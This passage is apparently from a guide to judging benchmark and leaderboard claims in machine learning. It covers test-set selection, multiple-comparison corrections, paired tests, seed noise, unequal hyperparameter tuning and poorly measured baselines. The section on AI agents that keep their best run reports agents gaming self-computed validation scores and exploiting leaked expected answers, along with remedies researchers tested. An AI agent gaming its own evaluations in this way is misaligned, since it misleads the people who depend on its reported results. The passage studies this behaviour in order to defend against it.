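In the same experiment, trying just three configurations was enough on four of the five benchmarks for selection on the test set to produce a detectable advantage over selection on validation data. The comparison becomes unfair if only one side selects on the test set, because that side gains an advantage that has nothing to do with its training method. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

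The evidence therefore supports trusting rankings on large, randomly chosen test sets to which all developers had similar access. It gives much less support for trusting a lead of 1 or 2 points on a small benchmark, or a comparison in which one method's developers submitted 200 times and the other's submitted twice.

### AI agents that keep the best run

AI agents can now write training code, run it, read the score and try again, which makes hundreds of hidden attempts easy to make. In *FML-bench* (2026), for example, each agent gets 100 steps to improve a machine learning program. An agent normally uses validation data to guide its search and choose its final submission, so the winning score on that data is likely to be too high.

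*AIRA_2* (2026) discusses earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions. Those experiments found that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they could choose their final submission by test score instead of validation score. This gap probably overstates the loss from poor selection, since choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test items. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to repeated use of the validation data and to agents gaming scores that they calculate themselves. Bugs can also produce high validation scores that the search treats as progress.

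One remedy is to take the choice of validation data away from the agent. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested this by having the surrounding software hold back a hidden part of the training data, which leaves less for training. It also tested giving agents strict instructions for validating their models. The instructions slightly improved the submissions that agents chose but made the best available submissions worse. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the gap may depend more on how many validation methods the agent has mixed together than on how many submissions it has made.

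Agents can also exploit feedback that is more detailed than a score. The first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used recordings of Quran recitation, and its report on failed cases included the expected answers. A better score could therefore come from a better algorithm or just from more memorized answers. For the second study, the researchers removed those answers from the report, let the agents optimize on 151 recordings and kept 107 for a final test that the agents could not run themselves.

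Making many attempts does not always lead to a worse choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined conventional automated searches for good settings and found that about 60% showed no overtuning, which occurs when a search moves to settings with a better validation score but worse results on new data. The figure may not apply to agents, which can rewrite the whole program and sometimes the validation procedure. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) makes the general point that an agent may lower its validation error by fitting the particular validation examples, even unintentionally.

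The best check is a test set that neither the agent nor its developers used during the search. *FML-bench* subtracts the improvement on test data from the improvement on validation data. A positive result suggests overfitting and a negative one suggests that the test items were harder, so an average that ignores the sign would mix the two cases.

### What to ask a submitter

Anyone who wants to use an entry as evidence for a training method should ask the team behind it:

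- How many variants did you score on this benchmark, including any you withdrew, and what did each one score? If the details are confidential, the number of variants, their average and their standard deviation are enough to estimate how much choosing the best one added.
- What data did you use to choose the published variant? If it was the leaderboard's own items or votes, ask for a score on new ones.
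- How often did you get feedback from the test set, and did you see only a total score or also which items were wrong?
- Did an automated search produce the entry? If so, ask for the number of runs, the validation and test scores of the chosen run, and who calculated them.
- Is the model on the leaderboard exactly the one that the public can use?
- How many attempts did you give the method you are comparing it with?

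Singh and colleagues want Arena to enforce much of this itself. They propose that it permanently publish the scores of all variants and limit private testing to, for example, three variants per provider at a time. They accept that companies have good reasons to test a model before announcing it. Publishing only the number and spread of the private scores would reveal less about unannounced models than publishing every score, and Arena could check the figures because it runs the tests.

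On a benchmark with public answers, only the team can know how many times it tried, and even the team may not know if it kept no record. In that case, the reader should treat the number of attempts as unknown and not assume that it was one.

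## Test differences when many entries are compared

A significance test produces a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two entries are equally good. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if its p-value is below 5%. This works for a single comparison chosen in advance, but a leaderboard allows thousands of comparisons, and some will pass the test by luck.

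### How false positives add up

If there is no real difference, a test at the 5% significance level has a 95% chance of finding nothing. Twenty such tests, if independent, have a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of all finding nothing, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests.

Many comparisons on a leaderboard share an entry, so they are not independent. Ten entries form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly is about 60%. This is lower than the 90% for 45 independent tests, but still far above the 5% for a single test.

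### Three corrections for one set of p-values

Suppose a team compares its model with six others and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.300. Without correction, five of the six differences are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of each test's chance of one, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests are related.

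Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. To see why this limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, suppose that k of the six comparisons involve no real difference. Before its first false positive, the procedure can have passed only the 6 − k real differences, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values without a real difference falls below 0.05/k is at most 5%. Holm's procedure finds every difference that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

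The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/6, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/6 and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and declares that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

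| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | yes (0.0083) | yes (0.0083) | yes (0.0083) |
| 0.009 | no (0.0083) | yes (0.0100) | yes (0.0167) |
| 0.012 | no (0.0083) | yes (0.0125) | yes (0.0250) |
| 0.030 | no (0.0083) | no (0.0167) | yes (0.0333) |
| 0.045 | no (0.0083) | no (stopped) | no (0.0417) |
| 0.300 | no (0.0083) | no (stopped) | no (0.0500) |

The numbers in brackets are the thresholds. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence, and comparisons that share an entry may meet neither condition.

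Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusions. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) made six comparisons between versions of a training constraint, with three seeds each. One version did worse than the baseline on every seed at all three training lengths. After a Bonferroni correction, the difference remained significant at two of the three lengths.

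### Why paired tests are sharper

Two entries can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, so the overlap check many readers use is too strict. If both scores have a standard error of 1 point, their 95% error bars separate only when the gap reaches 3.9 points, but an ordinary test of the difference finds a gap of 2.8 points significant. When both entries answered the same items, a paired test can usually detect an even smaller gap.

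Suppose entry A gets 720 of 1,000 items right and entry B gets 690. Their error bars overlap widely, running from 69.2% to 74.8% and from 66.1% to 71.9%, and a test that treats the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.14. But both entries got the same 660 items right and the same 250 wrong. They differ on only 90 items; A alone solved 60 and B alone solved 30. If the entries were equally good, those 90 items should split roughly like coin tosses. McNemar's test checks the split against that expectation and gives a p-value of about 0.002.

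For scores of any kind, the gain comes from the last term in this formula:

*variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B*

The covariance is large when both entries tend to do well or badly on the same items, and this makes the paired comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this improvement "free" because it requires no extra testing, but it does require item-by-item results, which many leaderboards don't publish. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, used such results from the first Open LLM Leaderboard to examine 40 pairs of models. The usual unpaired formula required about twice as many items as the paired one to detect the same gaps.

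Items can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Treating them as independent understates the standard error. For one reading test, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled it. Kotawala examined the models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro, which were 6.6 points apart. If the items were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and grouping the items by subject raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the 12,032 on the test. The exact figure is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects. The adjustment matters mainly to readers who want to know whether the lead would hold for subjects beyond these 14.

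### Noise from answers, items and training

A test is only as good as its estimate of the noise, and each source of noise requires a different kind of repetition.

| Source of noise | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Generated answers | Run the same model again on the same items |
| Choice of items | Test the same model on new items of the same kind |
| Training | Train again with a new seed and test on the same items |

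New items are often unavailable, so researchers use the bootstrap, which imitates new tests by drawing items at random from the existing one, with repeats. If a model answered each item only once, the bootstrap measures item noise and answer noise together. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the two by generating several answers per item. Answer noise was usually the larger part in comparisons between pairs of models, so averaging repeated answers greatly reduced the total noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, Wang estimates that the gap needed for significance falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging.

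Random variation in models' answers can change a ranking by itself. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking based on all runs combined, though only three closely matched models changed places.

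In an example from Miller with 198 items, using ten answers per item instead of one reduces the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, because item noise would remain.

Training noise takes the most compute to measure and varies a lot between methods. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) trained a small model three times with each of three methods. On the ToolMind test, the new method's scores ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, while each rival method's scores stayed within 1.6 points. On four other tests, the new method's standard deviation was only 1.7 to 3.1 points. So a team can't reuse an estimate of seed noise from another method, or even from another benchmark. In the Greek experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that seeds made more difference than any change to the data or recipe they tested.

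It may not matter much which random choices a seed controls. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with new starting values, five with a new data order and five with both. The standard deviations of the final loss (the measure of training error) were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, so changing either one alone produced almost as much variation as changing both.

### A set of plausible winners

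Readers often want to know only which entry is best. Multiple comparisons with the best, a method that the statistician Jason Hsu developed in the 1980s, returns a set of entries that contains the true best with at least 95% probability. The set has only one member if the top entry is clearly ahead, but many if many entries are close.

*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) describes a simple, cautious way to build such a set. Applied to a leaderboard, it works like this:

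1. Use the bootstrap to draw thousands of imitation tests, and score every entry on each one.
2. For each pair of entries, calculate how far the gap on the imitation test is from the real gap, in standard errors. Record the largest such deviation among all pairs.
3. Find the value that 95% of these largest deviations stay below.
4. Remove an entry if another one beats it by more than that many standard errors.

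Suppose five entries score 80.0, 79.2, 78.5, 77.0 and 74.0, and the procedure gives a margin of 2.5 points for every pair. The first three remain because they are within 2.5 points of the top score. The fourth and fifth drop out because they are 3 and 6 points behind it.

A test that only identifies which entries could be the best can rule out more entries than one that corrects for every pair, because it guards against fewer errors. Its set of candidates is wrong only if it leaves out the true best entry, which requires another entry to outscore the best one by more than the test's margin. With 100 entries, this can happen in 99 ways, as *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (2026) explains, while a correction for every pair covers 4,950 comparisons.

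*The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) applied multiple comparisons with the best to data modeled on six tasks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. When it resampled the prompts, the reported winner was the true best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% confidence sets contained the true best model at the intended rate, but they held 8 to 35 models. The paper found the same instability in a simulation of Chatbot Arena. *SOTA or Luck?* used a different method and placed 13 of 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified in the leading tier.

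The range of 0% to 58% may be less serious than it sounds for someone choosing a model, because picking one 0.1 points below the best counts as a failure, just like picking one 5 points below. It is a bigger problem for someone who argues that a method is better because it produced the winner. If the set contains 20 models trained with several methods, the benchmark can't show which method produced the best one.

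### Which tests belong to the family

The right correction depends on the claim. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recommends an ordinary interval for a pair named in advance, and a declared family of tests with a correction for a claim about the overall winner. The family has one test if a reader chose two entries before seeing their scores, but it includes every pair they might have picked if they searched the table for an impressive gap.

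The 4,576 models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard form about 10.5 million pairs, but the gap required for significance grows slowly with the number of pairs tested. It is about 2 standard errors for a single pair and about 5.9 after a Bonferroni correction for all 10.5 million.

Under a Bonferroni correction, every added entry makes it harder to identify the winner, even if that entry has no realistic chance of being best. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a method that mostly avoids this problem by correcting mainly for entries that do have a realistic chance. If five entries are close and hundreds are far behind, the correction is about as strict as it would be for five.

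A public board adds another difficulty, because nobody knows how many entries will arrive. One solution is to test only the entries present on a fixed date. Another is to divide the 5% over time, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first year's tests, 1.25% for the second year's and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but later entrants face stricter thresholds regardless of their quality.

Checking the same entries repeatedly also creates more chances for error. In a simulation in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) compared six equally accurate models 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. Their alternative stays valid at every check, but the set of models must be fixed in advance, so it doesn't solve the problem of open submissions.

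The family of tests includes unpublished attempts. If a team tested 12 variants against a baseline and reports only the lowest p-value, 0.01, the Bonferroni-adjusted value is 0.12. The software package *evalci* (2026) corrects for every comparison it runs, including those a user might leave out of a report. It can't correct for tests run elsewhere, and readers can't either unless they know about them.

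### Whether strict correction hides real gains

The main objection to these corrections is that they reduce statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. A test with 80% power for one comparison has about 32% power after a Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons. Restoring 80% power would take about 2.1 times as many items.

The loss matters most for small gaps. Kotawala classed a gap as resolved if the benchmark had enough items to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Of the 40 pairs, 11 were unresolved before correction and 14 after a Bonferroni correction. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were already unresolved before correction, and only one gap above 5 points became unresolved after it.

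Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for choosing which methods to test again, since a false positive wastes only another experiment. Holm's procedure is better for announcing that one method beats another. Where possible, a team can choose a promising pair on one set of items and test only that pair on fresh items. The second test then needs no correction for the number of pairs compared in the first step.

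### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A power calculation shows how easily a test can miss a real difference. For a paired comparison at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of items required is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item-by-item difference / gap²*

Suppose A is truly 3 points better than B and they differ on 15% of items. The variance is then about 0.149, and the formula gives a required sample of about 1,300 items. With 500 items, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the power is about 41%, so the test would find no significant difference in most such studies.

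Miller's version of this calculation uses a variance of 1/9 and gives 969 items for a 3-point gap. That variance is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the example, where a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores should give 1/12 and about 727 items. Many popular benchmarks are too small to detect a 3-point gap reliably by either estimate.

Showing that two entries are practically equal requires a different test. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would not matter, say 2 points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within 2 points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests, with limits fixed in advance. In the example with 500 items, the usual 90% interval extends about 2.8 points either way, so even two identical scores would not establish equality within 2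 points.

### One run per method

Reimers and Gurevych found that two models trained with the same method often differ by a statistically significant amount. A significant gap between single runs of two methods therefore can't establish which method is better.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team trains one model with each method and compares them on a large benchmark, where the paired standard error is 0.5 points, so any gap above about 1 point is significant. The two models will differ significantly about 73% of the time because of the seeds alone. Adding benchmark items makes this worse, since a more precise test detects smaller differences between the two runs. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help either, because the differences between the models are real.

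To test the methods, the team has to train several models with each and measure noise by the variation between runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points, detecting a 2-point difference between methods with 80% power takes about 16 runs per method, and a 4-point difference takes about 4 or 5. These figures assume that the standard deviation is known, and estimating it from a few runs adds uncertainty. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, warns that its own estimates from six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

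A large effect can be convincing with fewer runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained three models with a new method and three with a standard one. On the main accuracy measure, the worst new-method model beat the best standard one by more than 3 points. If the methods were equally good, the new method would take all three top places by luck 1 time in 20, so the order alone is modest evidence. The size of the gap makes the evidence much stronger, because runs of the same method differed by far less. Repeating runs with new seeds measures how much luck in training matters, but not whether both methods had equally good settings.

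## Give every method the same tuning effort

If a team spends weeks tuning its own method but tries the rival with only one set of copied settings, its own method can win on every seed without being better.

Suppose two equally good methods each average 60 across reasonable settings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A team that tries 50 configurations of its own method and runs the rival once can expect a best score of about 66.7 for its own method and 60 for the rival. Neither more test items nor a correction for the winner's curse would remove this lead, because the tuned model really is better than the untuned one. Giving the rival three trials would reduce the lead to about 4.2 points.

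### Calculating the expected best of n from real trials

Teams usually publish only their best trial, but the other scores can show what a smaller tuning budget would have achieved. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, proposed comparing methods by their expected best of n, with the same n for each. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting it for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. With B trials, the formula is

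*expected best of n = sum over i of v(i) × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)*

Here v(i) is the i-th lowest score, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a (zero if b is larger than a). To see why the formula works, suppose we pick n of the B trials at random. There are C(B, n) possible picks, and v(i) is the best score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of them, because the other n − 1 trials must all come from the i − 1 lower ones.

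Suppose five trials of method Y score 50, 55, 60, 62 and 70. These trials form ten pairs. The best score is 70 in four pairs, 62 in three, 60 in two and 55 in one, so the expected best of two is (4 × 70 + 3 × 62 + 2 × 60 + 55) / 10, or 64.1. Five trials of method X score 61, 62, 62, 63 and 64.

| Trials per method | Expected best of X | Expected best of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
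| 3 | 63.5 | 66.6 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 70.0 |

X is the better choice for a team that can run only one trial, and Y is better for a team that can run two or more. Unequal numbers of trials can put X ahead again. If X's developers run five trials of X and one of Y, they can expect X to score 64.0 and Y to score 59.4.

In real comparisons too, the best method can depend on the tuning budget. *Show Your Work* compares logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) with a neural network on a sentiment classification task, using 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below ten trials, and the network for larger ones. The paper also compares three ways of representing words, with the budget measured in hours. Simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours. Representations from a pretrained model called ELMo, used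 unchanged, were best between about six hours and a day, and training ELMo further on the task was best with ten days.

The formula above is a correction by Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The 2019 version sampled trials with replacement, so it could count the same trial twice, which makes its estimate too low. For Y it gives 63.2 instead of 64.1 at two trials, and 67.2 instead of 70 at five. In one case, in a simulation based on real results, Tang and colleagues found that the 2019 version ranked the wrong method first, on average, for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

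The original group replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) that the corrected formula varies more from one search to the next. They repeatedly drew 15 to 30 trials from 100 real ones for each of two text classifiers, and the corrected formula picked the wrong classifier more often than the 2019 version. The 2019 version also had the smallest average squared error in a simulation covering every budget from 1 to 30 trials, so they recommend it. But they counted wrong choices between classifiers only when the budget n equaled the number of trials run, B, where the corrected version returns the best observed score. The two versions nearly agree when n is much smaller than B, so the choice matters little to a team that runs many more trials than the budget it wants to describe.

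Both versions assume independent random trials, so they don't strictly apply if someone chose each configuration after seeing earlier results. They also can't predict the results of more than B trials.

If a team chooses settings on validation data and reports test scores, it should sort the trials by validation score and use their test scores as v(i). Bajgar and colleagues show that, for normally distributed scores, selecting on validation data multiplies the expected test gain by the correlation between validation and test scores. At a correlation of 0.5, the 6.7-point gain from 50 trials becomes about 3.4. In some of their experiments the correlation was almost zero, so extra trials would have barely raised the expected test score.

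### Identical settings are not equal tuning

Many papers call a comparison fair because every method used the same settings. But a learning rate that is ideal for one method may be poor for another, as in this invented example:

| Learning rate | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 70 | 64 |
| 0.000003 | 68 | 69 |
| 0.00001 | 61 | 71 |

If the developers use the new method's best learning rate for both methods, the new method leads by 6 points. If they use the older method's best rate for both, the older method leads by 10. When each method uses its own best rate, the older one leads by 1.

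*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares several ways to train AI caregivers, including PPO, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and two GRPO variants. GRPO is a relative of PPO that rates each answer against other answers to the same prompt. To make the comparison fair, all four methods use the same amount of computation, learning rate (0.000001) and batch size. This rules out differences in computation, but some of the gap between PPO and the new variant could still come from a learning rate that suits one better than the other.

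*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) runs ordinary GRPO with the new method's settings. For each of the other baselines it reproduces, it does three tuning runs and keeps the run that does best on held-out data. This is better than no tuning, but it is equal treatment only if the new method's settings also came from about three runs.

Another option is to tune only the competing method. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. It runs fine-tuning 27 times, with nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each of three datasets, but uses a single published recipe for GRPO. If GRPO wins, nobody can attribute the win to an untuned competitor. A loss would be harder to interpret, because GRPO might have needed different settings. The published recipe may also reflect earlier tuning that isn't part of the comparison.

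### How equal numbers of trials can still be unfair

Giving each method fifty trials is a much better rule than giving them all identical settings, but the search range also matters. Developers usually know roughly which values work for their own method. If they search a narrow range around those values and a very wide range for the rival, they will waste most of the rival's trials.

A method with more settings is also harder to tune. Suppose a trial succeeds only if every setting falls in the best fifth of its range. With two settings, a random trial has a 4% chance of success, and 50 trials have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. With six settings, 50 trials have only about a 0.3% chance. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, accept this disadvantage as fair because people who use the method will face the same difficulty. That is reasonable for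 someone with a budget of 50 trials, but a comparison at that budget doesn't show which method would be better after thorough tuning.

Prior knowledge of good settings is harder to count than a team's own trials. Lucic and colleagues point out that the research community had already tuned several popular models. A team that starts from the published settings for those models benefits from many trials it didn't run, whereas a new or obscure method has no such history.

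If the best value of a setting is at the edge of the range a team tried, the range may have been too narrow. Suppose a team tries learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths for the rival method and gets scores of 60, 64 and 69. The score was still rising at 4 millionths, so 8 millionths might have been better. The team should extend the range until scores fall on both sides of the best value. A best value at the edge can be harmless if the edge is a natural limit, such as 100% for a proportion. A best value in the middle suggests only that the team searched that setting well, since it may have fixed another setting at a bad value.

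### Three early re-evaluations

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in three fields tuned older methods properly and found that many reported advances shrank or disappeared.

Lucic and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They compared seven versions on four datasets, using nearly the same network design throughout. For each version and dataset, they tried 100 random configurations, chose the best and retrained it 50 times with new seeds. They scored the results with FID, which compares statistical features of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. The table gives average scores for three versions.

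| Version | Handwritten digits | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS GAN, from the original GAN paper | 6.8 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

WGAN GP was the best of the seven versions on faces by almost 9 points, but the worst on digits. A weak version with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues conclude that nearly all versions can reach similar scores with enough tuning. The results on faces don't support this well, since scores still ranged from 30.0 to 65.6 after 100 trials per version. A safer conclusion is that no version was best everywhere and that the ranking depended on the dataset and the budget.

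They also tried 50 trials per version within narrower ranges, which they had chosen using results on one dataset. These ranges worked well on the other datasets for NS GAN but less well for WGAN. Borrowing a search range from another dataset can therefore favor one method, even if every method gets the same number of trials.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automated tuner to compare an older network design, the LSTM, with two newer ones. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN), which had recently set records, and NAS, which had been designed by an automated search. The table shows each model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, on a standard collection of text. All the models had 24 to 28 million parameters.

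| Design | Earlier published result | After new tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the change, because Melis and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that a gap of 1.0 was large enough to be reliable. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the RHN by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the difference is probably because the RHN's developers had already tuned it more extensively, which they describe as nearly unavoidable when people develop a new method. They can't rule out that their own setup favored LSTMs. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the RHN tied.

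Settings tuned on one dataset also carried over badly to another. On a second collection of text, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings chosen for the first and 65.9 after new tuning (lower is better). Such thorough tuning takes a lot of compute. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM with six important settings. Melis and colleagues say a grid with five values per setting would need nearly 8,000 trials, but five values for each of six settings make 15,625 combinations.

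Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for example for use in image search. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers in this field reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Some of the low baseline scores seemed to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. That paper also tested another classic method, the triplet loss, with an important setting, the margin, at 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the older methods themselves.

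Musgrave and colleagues gave each of 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 50 rounds of automated tuning. In each round, they trained and validated the method on four different splits of the training data. They then did ten final runs with the best settings. The table shows how often the image the system ranked as most similar was of the right kind.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best other method |
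|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Newer methods did gain 3 or 4 points on two of the three datasets, so there was some progress, but much less than the papers claimed. Even this careful comparison had a fixed setting that hurt one method. Every method used batches of 32 images, which put FastAP at a disadvantage. When the researchers increased the batch size to 256 on the bird images, FastAP caught up with the rest.

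### New tuning for The Well's baselines

The same problem recurred in October 2026 with The Well, a large collection of physics simulations for training models that predict how fluids, stars and other systems change over time. The Well reported scores for four kinds of models but described them as examples that took little compute and received little or no tuning. Other researchers still used these scores as serious baselines for new methods.

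Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, tuned one of these models, the TFNO. They tried tens of configurations per dataset and kept the original limit of 12 hours per run. Their models were at a disadvantage because they received only one moment of each simulation before predicting the next, while the published baselines could use up to four. The tuned TFNO still had lower errors than both published versions of this type of model on 15 of 17 tasks.

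Tuning made the error 22 times smaller on a task about sound waves in a maze, but barely changed it on some simulations of stars. On a task about mixing fluids, all four published baselines had errors above 10 on a scale where always predicting the average would score 1, while the tuned model scored 0.13. Readers should have been suspicious of those baselines well before the retuning, because they did much worse than a constant guess.

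These results don't show that the TFNO is the best kind of model for The Well, because Pincha and colleagues didn't tune the competing models and trained each chosen configuration only once. The 12-hour limit also applied to each run, not to the whole search. A search over 30 configurations can therefore take up to 360 hours, compared with up to 12 for a baseline run once.

Even the new search was limited. The chosen learning rate was the highest or lowest candidate on 4 of the 17 tasks. The search tried only four and six layers, and six did better on 12 tasks. Seven of the chosen runs hit the time limit while their errors were still falling. On the maze task, a new search with 36 hours per run cut the error by a further factor of 4.7. The winning model was larger and used a lower learning rate, so a time limit can affect both the final score and which settings look best.

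### Under-measured baselines in reasoning research

Many recent papers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The baseline is often the same model before this training. It has no training settings to tune, but it needs a suitable prompt, a good way to extract its answers and a sensible sampling temperature (which controls how random its answers are).

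Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers of this kind. Most of them reported scores for the starting model that were well below the official results for Qwen, the family of open models the papers used, so it was unclear how much the training had helped. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the correctly measured starting model. Suppose a starting model scores 50% with a poor prompt and 62% with a suitable one, and the trained model scores 60%. A paper that used the poor prompt would report a gain of 10 points, even though the trained model scored 2 points lower than the starting model with a suitable prompt.

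This could explain some surprising results, such as improvements from random rewards. Training may teach the model to write answers in a format the grading software can read, which a better prompt could do without training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that many reported gains depended on the prompt format, the sampling settings and the seed.

A surprising result may come from a badly measured baseline, but it may also be genuine and apply only to some models and kinds of problem. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, re-examined claims that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset and that rewards need not be very accurate. They trace the conflicting findings to how well the model already suits the task.

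Poor measurement is easy to fix because the starting model already exists. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) tests models before and after training on the same questions, with the same answer formats, temperatures and budgets. As with learning rates, a shared temperature may suit one model better than the other, so it is worth trying several for each and choosing on separate validation questions.

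Repeated training is still rare in this field. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on how reinforcement learning assigns credit to the steps in a model's work. Only 1 of 15 papers on reasoning, and 9 of 27 on agents and mixed tasks, reported results from repeated training runs. An earlier version listed the gains that papers reported, but the final version omits them because the models, data and budgets differed too much for a valid comparison.

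### What a tuning report must contain

The COSEAL research network, which studies how to choose and configure algorithms, published guidelines in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025). The main rule is that a baseline should get the same treatment as the new method, including the same tuning budget. If the developers adjusted their method by hand, they should put similar effort into the baseline. Eimer and colleagues also recommend using the same search procedure for every method and justifying any exception.

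Readers can check this only if the paper describes the tuning. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, *Show Your Work* found none that reported everything it recommends. A useful report covers the following for each method, including the baselines:

- **Settings and ranges.** List every setting that the team varied, the values it allowed and the values of the settings it kept fixed. Eimer and colleagues advise that the range should include existing default values and be wide enough to contain the best ones.
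- **Search procedure.** Say whether the team chose configurations at random, from a grid, with an automated tuner or by hand.
- **Number of trials.** Include failed trials and those from the method's development, or at least estimate how many there were.
- **Rule for choosing the winner.** Name the data and the measure that decided which configuration to keep.
- **Computation.** Give the total for the search as well as the cost of the final run.
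- **All trial scores.** These let readers calculate the expected best of n and see whether the winner changes with the budget.
- **Winning settings.** Point out any that lie at the edge of their range, and say whether the team searched further.
- **How the final runs ended.** Pincha and colleagues recommend stating how long each model trained and whether it was still improving when it stopped.
- **Repeated runs.** Report the scores from new seeds at the chosen settings separately from the tuning trials, because the best tuning trial may have been lucky.

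## Match compute, base model and data

Giving each method fifty trials is still unequal treatment if one method's trials take twice as long. A compute-matched comparison gives each method the same stated amount of computation. But researchers can measure computation in several ways, and their choice can change which method wins.

### What "the same compute" can mean

The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For language models, a good approximation is

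*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

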